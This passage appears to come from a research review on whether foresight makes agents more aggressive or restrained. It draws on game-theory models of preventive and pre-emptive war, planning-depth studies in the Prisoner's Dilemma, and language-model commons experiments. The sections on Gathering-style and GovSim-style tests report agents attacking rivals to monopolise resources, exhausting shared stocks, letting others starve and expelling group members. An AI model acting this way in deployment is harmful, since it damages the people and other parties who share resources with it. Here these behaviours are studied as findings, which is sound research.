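| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

The jump from 27% to 63% is strong evidence that people fight more when victory has a future value. The students responded much less to the size of that value. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the advantage of conflict from 15 points to 75, but the overall rate of conflict hardly changed. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that risk aversion may have kept some students from fighting.

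The design was also simpler than the situation it represents. Each student made one choice per match, a settlement in the first round held for all later rounds, and nobody could break an agreement or punish an opponent. The experiment therefore shows that people can see the long-term value of eliminating a rival, but not how they would behave if they had to maintain peace in every round.

The result may also depend on whether the damage from fighting is fixed or varies with how heavily the players are armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, a later paper that builds on this experiment, compares a model of each kind and finds that cooperation is more likely when the damage varies.

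### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A player may also launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Fearon models this with two states that divide a resource worth 1 in each round. State A proposes a division, and state B accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole resource for good. A's chance of winning starts at p₁, rises to p₂ in the second round, and stays there.

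Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will accept without fighting. B can see this coming in the first round. Even if A offers B the entire resource in that round, B does better to fight at once when:

γp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − γ)²

Let c be the value B loses by fighting, and suppose p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 0.2. At γ = 0.3, B expects 0.80 from war and up to 1.07 from peace, so the two can avoid fighting. At γ = 0.7, B expects 2.13 from war and at most 1.56 from peace. With these numbers, B switches to war when γ passes 0.5.

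In this model, B fights because of the terms it would have to accept later, once A is stronger. This can happen even if B judges A's strength correctly and doesn't expect A to attack. Both states would prefer a deal in which A kept its future demands modest, since a deal avoids the losses of a war, but A can't guarantee that it will keep the deal once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. An outside party that could enforce the deal would solve it, and A might solve it by giving up some of its future strength in advance.

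Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war. Fighting breaks out when one side's power is about to grow by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. In Powell's version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the resource in every later round, and A's chance of winning rises by Δ. Very patient states fight if:

Δ(1 − d) > d

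If war destroys a fifth of the resource, A's chance of winning has to rise by more than 0.25 for B to attack. If the rise is smaller, B keeps the peace at any γ.

In Fearon's model, by contrast, a patient enough B will fight over any increase in A's chance of winning, however small. This is because Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits, while in Powell's version the damage lasts as long as the benefits do. So whether patience alone can lead to a preventive attack depends on whether the damage is temporary or permanent.

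*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested Fearon's model on students, using the numbers in the example above. Each pair had a 0.3 or 0.7 probability of going on to another round, and 36 students took part at each probability. The student in A's position offered the student in B's position a share of a resource worth one point per round. If B refused, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided who kept the resource. Everyone played every other student in the session once, and then the whole process repeated.

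| First-round offers rejected | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First time through, all offers | 55% | 54% |
| Second time through, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| Second time through, offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

No overall difference appeared until students had played the game once through, and even then the difference across all offers was statistically weak (p = 0.08, one-sided test). Players in both groups nearly always rejected offers below half, probably regardless of what they thought about the future, so generous offers are a better test. Among offers of 0.7 or more, the difference was large and significant (p < 0.01).

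The experiment supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, because the students' behavior was still far from the model's predictions. The model predicts that B rejects every first offer at 0.7 and none at 0.3, where A should offer 0.73. At 0.3, however, the offers averaged only 0.63 the second time through, and half of all first offers failed.

Tingley also ran the 0.7 version with a game theory class. Some students played before a lecture on repeated games and others after it. Those who had heard the lecture were 9% more likely to reject a first offer, but the confidence interval ran from −5% to 25%, so the lecture may have made no difference. The comparison was small, but it varied how well people understood the game while keeping the importance of the future the same, which is the kind of evidence the popular claim about capable AI agents needs.

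### The advantage of striking first

A player attacks pre-emptively because whoever strikes first is more likely to win. Suppose either side wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the other side does, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 of the prize to either side, so each needs a peaceful share of at least 0.6 to hold back. Those shares add up to 1.2, more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both sides. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, an even split would be just enough.

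Fearon's version of this calculation covers a single period and has no discount factor. Powell extends it to future periods by treating restraint as a loss of power. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately lowers its own odds of winning. If the odds are again 0.7 and 0.3, and war permanently destroys a fifth of the resource, Powell's condition predicts fighting when the discount factor γ is above about 0.79. As with preventive attacks, patience cannot cause a war if the first-strike advantage is too small compared with the damage.

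Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage leaves fewer deals both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) combines several of these conditions in a simulation of civilisations in space. Each civilisation's technology grows at its own pace, and a more advanced civilisation can destroy a weaker one within its reach. The civilisations plan by simulating possible futures and discount later rewards. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even those that preferred not to harm others sometimes attacked first when unsure what a growing neighbour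 would want.

The simulation leaves out much of what might deter an attack. Attacks arrive instantly, and a successful one leaves no survivors to take revenge. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge an earlier argument that real civilisations would hold back because an attack might fail, the target might outgrow the attacker before the attack arrived, or other civilisations might notice and turn on the attacker.

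*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) works out how much such unseen third parties matter. In one example, an agent knows that a rival will attack it at every later step. Over two later steps, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 steps if it attacks first, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But a third agent that it has not noticed might punish it for attacking, or might have helped it if it had not attacked.

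Dam calculates how likely such an intervention can be before striking first is no longer guaranteed to be the better choice. The limit is 0.445 over two later steps, 0.398 over six, and 0.039 over 200. It falls because third parties get more opportunities to help or harm the agent as the number of steps grows, while the advantage of striking levels off, since the agent has a one-in-ten chance of being lost at each step anyway. An agent that looks further ahead therefore needs to be more certain that nobody else will intervene. These limits allow for the worst case, so striking may still be the better choice above them, depending on what the agent believes the third parties would do.

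### What each feature predicts

The table lists the predicted effect of a higher γ on attack, or on defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the row on third parties, foresight means the number of steps the agent considers.

| Feature of the game | Effect of more foresight | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack costs something now and pays later, with no retaliation | More attack | The total gain exceeds the cost |
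| Short removals or plentiful apples | None | The total gain never covers the cost |
| Defection pays now and brings lasting punishment | Less defection is possible | The players recognise defection and adopt a rule that punishes it |
| Attack pays later, and lasting retaliation follows | More attack, then less | The agent predicts the retaliation, and the removal is short enough |
| The loser is out for good | More attack | The attacker is likely to win, or peace is costly to guard |
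| A rival will soon be stronger and cannot bind itself | More attack | The shift in power is large compared with any lasting damage |
| Whoever strikes first has better odds | More attack | The advantage is large compared with the damage |
| Unseen third parties may step in | Weaker case for attack | The agent cannot rule out their help or retaliation |

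## What happens when only the depth of planning is changed?

Most of the predictions so far concern patience. Planning depth is easier to isolate, because a researcher can change how many moves an agent simulates without changing anything else about it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Extra depth made an agent cooperate slightly less with one kind of partner and far more with another.

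### How the planner works

A game usually lasts 100 rounds, and the payoffs are R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. The agent values each outcome as a blend of the two players' payoffs:

value = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

The weight λ runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for an agent that counts only its partner's payoff. It stays fixed throughout a game. In each round, an agent with a planning depth of H rounds does the following:

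1. It lists every possible sequence of H moves. With two moves to choose from, there are 2 sequences at a depth of one, 4 at two and 8 at three.
2. It steps through each sequence and predicts the partner's reply in each round, taking into account the moves it has simulated so far.
3. It adds up the values of the predicted outcomes, plus a bonus for moves that would reveal more about the partner. Each round counts equally, so there is no discount factor.
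4. It picks a sequence at random, favouring those with higher totals, and plays only the first move.
5. It sees what the partner did and plans again from the start.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the partner is about to cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3 to the agent this round and defecting is worth 3.5, so an agent that plans one round ahead will usually defect. The table shows what happens when the agent plans two rounds ahead, against a partner that always cooperates and against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. It leaves out the information bonus.

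| Agent's next two moves | Total against a partner that always cooperates | Total against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 6.5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 7 | 4.5 |

Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next round. But the agent plays only the first move before it plans again, and each new plan also ends in defection, so the agent keeps cooperating.

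### Two kinds of partner

In the main comparison, the agent played with a partner that had the same λ and planned only one round ahead. The table shows how often both players cooperated, averaged over 20 runs.

| λ | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
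| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Planning three rounds ahead instead of one reduced the pair's mutual cooperation by about five rounds in every hundred at λ = 0.3, and by about seven at λ = 0.4. At 0.5 and above, it made almost no difference.

The payoffs explain why planning depth matters only for middle values of λ. Whatever its partner does, an agent prefers to defect if its λ is below 0.2 and to cooperate if its λ is above 0.4, so looking further ahead changes little. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent's preferences form a game of Chicken, in which it does best to defect if its partner cooperates and to cooperate if its partner defects.

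That may also be why extra depth reduced cooperation here. A partner playing Chicken is more likely to give way to a defector than to punish one. In Albarracin and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the modelled partner cooperates with probability 0.881 if the agent cooperates and 0.998 if it defects. A planner with a model like this would not predict retaliation. Albarracin and colleagues similarly explain that cooperating now gained the agent little extra cooperation later, so longer plans slightly favoured starting with a defection.

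The agent also played against partners with fixed strategies, at λ = 0.3 and over 60 rounds. Against tit-for-tat, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation rate from 0.470 to 0.947 and its average payoff from 2.37 to 2.93. The extra round of planning made no large difference against any of the other fixed partners.

To find the cause, Albarracin and colleagues measured how strongly the agent's own move affected its prediction of the partner's next move. Against tit-for-tat, the agent put the probability of the partner's cooperation 0.99 higher after cooperating than after defecting. For the other partners, the difference was between about −0.005 and 0.08. Extra depth can change an agent's first move only if the agent predicts different responses to different first moves.

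### Prediction, planning and concern for others

An agent can predict its partner well without giving any weight to its partner's payoff. Albarracin and colleagues separated the two by comparing three agents, all planning one round ahead:

| Agent | λ | Learns to predict its partner | Mutual cooperation with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | No | 0.00 |
| Prediction only | 0 | Yes | 0.00 |
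| Prediction and concern | 0.6 | Yes | 0.95 |

Learning to predict the partner did not help a selfish agent, and accurate prediction did not protect a generous one. Against a partner that always defected, a generous agent with a λ of 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated in nearly every round. It earned nothing, while its partner earned 5 points per round.

The comparison shows that prediction and concern for others are different, but it doesn't show that selfish agents need such concern to cooperate. A selfish agent that plans only one round ahead does best by defecting whatever it predicts, so better predictions don't help it.

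In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) varied how far ahead agents planned. The agents used the same payoffs, put no weight on the partner's payoff, and learned from experience how the partner responds. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that planned one round ahead never achieved mutual cooperation, while one that planned three rounds ahead achieved it in about 96% of rounds. Prediction and planning together can therefore replace concern for the partner, as long as the partner reciprocates. Albarracin and colleagues also suggest that patient self-interest might have some of the same effect as λ in their model.

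### When extra depth only adds randomness

Researchers can easily mistake a change in randomness for an effect of foresight. The planner chooses actions at random but is more likely to pick those with a higher total value, and larger gaps between totals make its choices more predictable. Some planners divide each total by the number of rounds to get an average per round. Dividing by more rounds shrinks the gaps further, so a deeper planner chooses more randomly even if looking ahead reveals nothing new.

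The agent in the earlier example, facing a partner that always cooperates, shows how large this effect can be. When it plans one round ahead, defecting is worth 0.5 more than cooperating, and at the level of randomness used in Albarracin and colleagues' analysis, it defects with probability 0.88. With two rounds and undivided totals, the probability is still 0.88 because the partner's behaviour never changes. If the agent divides the totals by the number of rounds, the probability falls to 0.73 with two rounds and 0.66 with three. The agent would seem to become more cooperative as it planned further ahead, but its choices would only have become more random. For the same reason, an agent that leaned towards cooperating would seem to become less cooperative.

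Albarracin and colleagues left the totals undivided in their main comparison for this reason, but their test of different payoffs may have the problem they warn about. That test covered the standard payoffs, a version with weak temptation (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2) and one with high temptation (R = 5, S = 0, T = 8, P = 1). Its agents used a simpler, fixed model of their partner. As planning depth increased, mutual cooperation fell wherever it had started high and rose slightly in the one case where it had started low.

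Randomness alone would also produce this result. The last column of the table estimates mutual cooperation at a depth of four if looking ahead had no effect except to divide one agent's totals by four. The estimate assumes that the agents choose independently and that only one plans ahead.

| Payoffs | λ | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 4, from randomness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
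| Weak temptation | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weak temptation | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| High temptation | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The match is very close, and the general formula in the paper's methods section divides by the number of rounds. If the payoff test used that formula, we can learn almost nothing about foresight from its results. Another version, in which the agents learned about each other, fits the main comparison better. Deeper planning reduced cooperation at λ = 0.3 under the standard and high-temptation payoffs, increased it slightly under weak temptation, and had no visible effect at λ = 0.5 or 0.7.

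### Accidental defections

Planning further ahead may also affect how an agent responds to mistakes. In Mahadew and Shock's experiments, each player's intended move had a fixed probability, ε, of flipping to the opposite move, so an agent that saw a defection had to judge whether its partner had meant it.

Mahadew and Shock worked out how many defections an agent should forgive over a window of h rounds, using the same h for the agent's planning depth. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that a partner will intend to cooperate in the next round, after both have intended to cooperate in this one. The probability that the partner intends to cooperate throughout the window is then pʰ. The agent should put the defections down to accident as long as there are no more than k of them, where k is the following number rounded down:

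½ × (h + ln[pʰ / (1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / ε])

When 10% of moves flipped, the agents learned a p of 0.907, which gives:

| Window (rounds) | Defections the agent should forgive | Probability of unbroken intent to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.38 |

A longer window lets the agent tolerate more accidents, but it also makes the partner less likely to intend cooperation throughout it. When 15% of moves flipped, the probability that the partner intended to cooperate in a given round was only 0.76, so the probability of unbroken cooperation fell below one half within three rounds. Mahadew and Shock use this to explain a sudden collapse in cooperation between agents with five-round windows. Mutual cooperation was 0.80 at 5% noise, 0.60 at 10% and 0.25 at 15%, close to the calculated probabilities of 0.79, 0.61 and 0.26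 for five unbroken rounds. They caution that three points are too few to establish the relationship.

Their own runs at different depths give little support to the idea that longer windows reduce cooperation. At 10% noise, agents that inferred intentions and updated their partner model every 50 rounds reached a mutual cooperation rate of 0.66 when they planned one round ahead, and 0.74 when they planned three, five or ten. If cooperation followed the calculated probability, it should have fallen by about half between three rounds and ten. It did not fall, though the agents may have learned a different p at each depth.

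Deeper planning reduced cooperation among agents that treated every observed move as intended. At 5% noise, when the agents updated their partner model every five rounds, mutual cooperation fell from 0.42 at a depth of one to 0.17 at three and 0.03 at ten. When they updated every 50 rounds, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.59. A few accidental moves distort a partner model more when it is updated often, and deeper planning probably amplified the errors. Against tit-for-tat at the same noise level, however, planning three rounds ahead instead of one raised mutual cooperation from 0.01 to about 0.80.

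When copies of the same agent played each other without noise, even those that planned only one round ahead cooperated 99% of the time, although a selfish one-round planner should defect. In the agents' model, the partner's predicted move can depend on the agent's own move in the same round, and two identical learners will often make the same choice. Each agent may therefore have learned, wrongly, that cooperating makes its partner cooperate. If so, self-play makes these agents look more cooperative than they would be with a different partner.

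### Training language models to anticipate others

In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models foresight through training. Their method, Foresight Policy Optimization, adds a term to PPO, a standard training method that makes replies more likely if they earned a better reward than expected. The new term estimates how a model's reply will change what the other player learns, and how that change will affect the model's own reward. The model learns to anticipate how the other player will adapt, but it does not simulate more moves when it plays.

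The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B on two conversation games, with copies of the same model playing both sides. In the cooperative game, a speaker gives clues to help a listener identify an object. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word. Adding the same foresight term to training improved results in both games.

Wang, Duan and colleagues then tested the models on seven other games, but reported only scores, not how often the models cooperated or attacked. After training on both conversation games, Llama averaged 60.1 with the foresight term and 56.7 without it, while Qwen averaged 64.3 with it and 62.1 without it. The test closest to a social dilemma is Diner, in which people who split a restaurant bill are tempted to order expensive dishes. Its scores moved in no consistent direction. Qwen's fell from 27.0 to 20.3 when it was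 trained only on the cooperative game, but rose from 22.5 to 26.9 when it was trained only on the competitive one.

In Battle, a shooting contest, models trained with the foresight method scored higher than those trained with PPO in five of six comparisons. They may have chosen their targets better, shot more often or held their fire at the right moments. So the experiment shows that this kind of training can improve play, but not whether it makes language models more aggressive.

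### From two moves to larger games

The finding most likely to hold in larger games is that planning depth matters only when the agent expects its current move to change what happens later. This follows from how lookahead works and does not depend on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, because it changed with λ, the partner and how often agents updated their models.

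Experiments on language models point the same way, though they do not control planning depth. In *SODE* (2026), a prompt to think long-term kept models cooperating with a generous partner but not with an extortionate one. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), making a trust game longer helped some models and hurt others.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's move affects the future only through the partner's response. In Gathering, a hit also removes the rival, so it changes the future even if the rival never retaliates. In the earlier apple example, if every step counts equally, the attack breaks even at step 10, so a planner that looks ten steps ahead or fewer has no reason to attack. If the rival returns and fights for the rest of the game, the gain is gone by step 80. A planner that looks 11 to 79 steps ahead would then attack, while one that looks further would not.

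An experiment limited to three or ten steps would miss both changes. Researchers also couldn't simply run the same planner at greater depth. It has to check 8 action sequences to look three steps ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would have to check more than eight billion to look 11 steps ahead in Gathering, which has eight available actions. A planner for Gathering would have to search selectively, so its choices would depend on which futures it examined as well as how far ahead it looked.

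## Does foresight lead to restraint when a shared resource can run out?

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the players take, so even a patient agent has no reason to leave any. If new apples could grow only from existing ones, an agent that looks ahead would have a reason to hold back, because taking too many would leave it fewer later. A shared stock that regrows but collapses when players take too much is called a common-pool resource.

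### The value of leaving an apple

Suppose a patch can hold 20 apples and now has 12, and whatever the players leave doubles before the next round. A lone player who takes six apples leaves six, which grow back to 12. If the player takes only five, the remaining seven become 14, so it can take eight in the next round and still leave six. Giving up one apple now brings two extra apples in the next round, which is worthwhile if γ is above 0.5.

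With two players taking three apples each, one could take two instead. The patch again grows to 14, but the patient player's gain now depends on its rival:

| What the rival does | Patient player's gain | Restraint pays when γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps taking three apples | 2 apples, one round later | 0.50 |
| Waits another round, then takes half the extra apples | 2 apples, two rounds later | 0.71 |
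| Takes half the extra apples at once | 1 apple, one round later | Never |
| Takes all the extra apples | Nothing | Never |

If the rival immediately takes half or more of the extra apples, restraint isn't worthwhile, however patient the player is. Restraint is even less worthwhile in larger groups, because a player who gives up one apple and shares the two extra apples equally with four others gets back only 0.4 of an apple.

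Patience does more to stop a player from destroying the patch than from taking slightly too much. A player could take all nine apples that its rival leaves, but nothing would grow back. Taking three apples every round is worth 3/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, and this is more than nine if γ is above about 0.67. A patient player may still gain by taking slightly too much without emptying the patch.

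### Prompting and steering models towards the long term

In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to change how much weight language-model agents give to the future. The agents, which used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, played a text version of the game Common Harvest.

Two agents share two regions, each with room for five apples. At each step, an agent can move to either region, collect an apple or wait. A region then grows a new apple with a probability equal to the fraction of its apples that remain, which is 0.8 with four apples left and 0.2 with one. An empty region never recovers. Each apple earns 5 points. The game ends after 50 steps, or earlier if both regions are empty.

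All the agents aimed to earn as much reward as possible. Some prompts also included statements from a psychology questionnaire about how much people consider future consequences. Nguyen and colleagues list these statements in an extended abstract with the same title. Five describe long-term thinking, such as being "willing to sacrifice your immediate happiness or well-being" for a later outcome. Seven describe short-term thinking, such as ignoring warnings about future problems.

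For other agents, the researchers kept the original prompt and changed the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. They compared the activations produced by long-term and short-term statements and found the main direction in which the two sets differed. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations in layers 20 to 60 while the model chose its moves. Changing the multiple made the agent's behaviour more or less long-term.

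Agents whose only goal was to earn reward emptied the regions early and earned little, and agents with the short-term statements were even greedier. Agents with the long-term statements held back when apples ran low, either by waiting or by checking the other region, so the apples lasted longer and the two agents earned more in total. Qwen agents steered towards the long term also made the apples last.

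The long-term statements did not achieve this alone. All these prompts also included practical advice on avoiding invalid moves, keeping track of past events, and avoiding uncoordinated actions that could do irreversible damage. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this advice changed the results:

| Agent's prompt | Llama: reward | Llama: steps until depletion | Qwen: reward | Qwen: steps until depletion |
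|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn reward only | +8.0 | +6.85 | −1.0 | +3.8 |
| Short-term statements | +4.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Long-term statements | +30.75 | +0.3 | +43.75 | +10.0 |

For Qwen agents with the long-term statements, the advice added almost nine apples' worth of value and delayed depletion by ten steps. It did little for short-term agents. Caring about the future seems to have helped most when the agent also had guidance on how to protect it.

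The researchers then put nine Llama agents together for up to 200 steps, with room for ten apples per region. Some agents had the long-term statements, and the rest had only the goal of earning reward. Groups with more long-term agents collected more apples, so restraint helped the group. But an agent that holds back may still earn less than it would by taking the apples others have left.

In another test, groups of five agents using Llama 3 70B could reason at length and talk to each other as they fished a lake, grazed sheep on a pasture, or ran factories that polluted a river. Over 20 runs, long-term agents, whether prompted or steered, made the resource last longer and harvested more than self-interested agents, whose only goal was to earn reward. The steered agents also talked more about sustainability, although they had the same prompts as the self-interested agents. The steering result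 is better evidence that the model weighs the future differently, because telling the prompted agents that they are willing to make sacrifices is close to instructing them to hold back.

How the researchers found the steering direction made a large difference. They compared a direction based on the full questionnaire with one based on a single pair of sentences about preferring long-term or short-term benefits:

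| Scenario | Reward, full questionnaire | Reward, single pair | Rounds until depletion, full questionnaire | Rounds until depletion, single pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 289 | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 111 | 9 | 2 |
| Pollution | 302 | 108 | 10 | 2 |

In Common Harvest, steering Llama agents beyond a strength of about 0.1 made the apples last longer but did not increase the agents' earnings, because they left apples uncollected even when taking them was safe. Depletion time alone can therefore be misleading, since an agent that never collects anything would get a perfect score. With very strong steering, the models produced text unrelated to the game.

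The larger limitation for studying aggression is that Common Harvest has no attack action. An agent can preserve apples only by leaving them unpicked, and it can't stop its rival from taking them. If it could remove the rival, giving weight to future rewards might lead it to attack.

### When agents can remove each other

Perolat and colleagues had already studied a commons with an attack action in 2017. Like the agents in Gathering, theirs learned by trial and error with a default γ of 0.99. At each step, an apple had a 10% chance of growing back if more than four others remained within two squares, 5% if three or four did, 1% if one or two did, and zero if none did.

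An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples, but groups of agents with the same γ learned to take all the apples on their map. This fits the example above, where a patient player has good reason to leave apples if nobody else will take them.

The apple stock began to recover after about 1,500 episodes of training, once agents had learned to fire at each other. At first they fired only when apples were very scarce, but later they also fired when apples were more plentiful. By the end, the group harvested slightly more than it had before the collapse, even though agents spent much more time out of the game.

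To test whether the attacks had caused the recovery, Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam. Those agents often exhausted the apples before an episode ended, and their final sustainability score was considerably lower. The attacks had therefore reduced over-use by keeping harvesters out of the game, not by leading them to harvest with restraint.

Some fighting protected the apples, but the agents also fired more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did. Yet the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

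When the researchers gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent claimed a small territory, kept others out and harvested it sustainably. The other eleven mostly exhausted the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more apples than they did, so its attacks preserved part of the stock mainly for its own benefit.

Inequality could also arise when every agent had the beam. On maps divided by walls into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region had denser apples. On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

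γ stayed the same as the agents went from peace to conflict, so these results don't show that greater patience caused the attacks. Perolat and colleagues also plotted the payoffs in groups that mixed agents with γ values of 0.9 and 0.99, but drew no conclusion about patience from the comparison.

### Do stronger models harvest more sustainably?

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the test on which Nguyen and colleagues based their fishing, pasture and pollution scenarios. Five copies of a language model share a stock of up to 100 units, such as tons of fish in a lake. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below five. The five agents can therefore take ten tons each a month from a full lake indefinitely.

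Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and counted how often the stock survived for 12 months. It survived in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, 47% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4-turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 7% with GPT-4. With the other ten models, the stock collapsed in every run, usually in the first month or two. Among these models, the more capable ones showed more restraint, the opposite of what one might expect from the popular claim about aggression. But agents in GovSim cannot attack, so the result applies only to over-use.

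The researchers also tested skills that might explain the difference. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch when asked on their own kept the stock alive longer in the group game, and this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. The ability to work out the sustainable limit accurately while predicting what others would take accounted for 82%. These results are consistent with better prediction leading to restraint, but stronger models tend to be better at many things, so the correlations cannot show that foresight was the cause.

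Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time when they decided alone. Conversation seems to have made up for much of this weakness. When the researchers stopped the more successful models from talking, over-use rose by 22%. Adding a newcomer that aimed to maximise its own profit reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The sentence was meant to make agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and it extended survival by four months on average. But *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that most of the improvement came from the number in the sentence, not from this moral principle. The agents may have needed help working out how much they could take more than they needed a reason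 to care about the future.

Silverio and colleagues also found that a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the stock, which contradicts the original conclusion that only the largest models succeed. In another replication, van Erven et al., in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Model size was therefore a poor predictor of success.

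Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, got the same passes and failures as Piatti and colleagues for the models they retested in the fishing scenario. They then mixed DeepSeek-V3, which had succeeded, with GPT-4o-mini, which had failed in the first month:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
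| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o-mini agents often reduced their catches after the others explained the problem, but agents could talk only after the first harvest. With three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock had usually collapsed by then. As in the apple example, restraint by some players did not help when too many others took what they left.

Curvo and colleagues also changed the story while keeping the mathematics equivalent. Agents now shared a house and had to remove trash, at some personal sacrifice, before it built up and made the house unlivable. Eight of the 11 models tested lasted 12 months in every run, compared with only three in the fishing scenario. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, but never did so when fishing. Both scenarios required the same lookahead, so failing at fishing does not prove that a model lacks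 the foresight to succeed.

### Results from newer models

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a harder version of GovSim's fishing scenario. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive and could save any surplus. The table shows the results when the lake was large enough for everyone and agents could talk but not make binding rules. Each model had five runs of up to 12 rounds.

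| Model | Runs completed with no one starving | Average rounds | Rounds with over-harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 10.0 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 12.0 | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 11.8 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 8.4 | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 12.0 | 0% |

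Larger models did not consistently do better. Sonnet outperformed the smaller Haiku, but Mistral Large did worse than Mistral Small. Haiku and Mistral Large failed for opposite reasons. Haiku agents quickly exhausted the lake, while Mistral Large agents never over-harvested but let some of their group starve even though the lake could have fed them all. With only five runs per model, small differences mean little, but both of these patterns appeared in every run.

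Rehm also tested a lake that shrank until its sustainable harvest could feed only four of the five agents. In this version, agents could write laws as computer programs and vote on them, including laws that expelled a member. Only 2.5% of runs ended without anyone starving. When the models used extended reasoning, 27.5% did, and every successful group had expelled members. Like the beam in Perolat and colleagues' game, expulsion protected the stock by reducing the number of harvesters.

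When Rehm instead gave the group a reserve of 100 units, 27.5% of runs again succeeded, but all five agents remained in ten of those 11 runs. The success rate alone does not show that the reserve led groups to share, while the other change led them to remove members.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares different levels of patience more directly. Four copies of a model share an energy reserve, and each tries to keep its own electricity supply running. The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full. Agents can use less energy or contribute what they can spare, but they cannot talk or see what the others take.

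GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20% higher than its maximum regrowth rate, they almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Most of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the game, so the agents had protected their early supply but left themselves short later.

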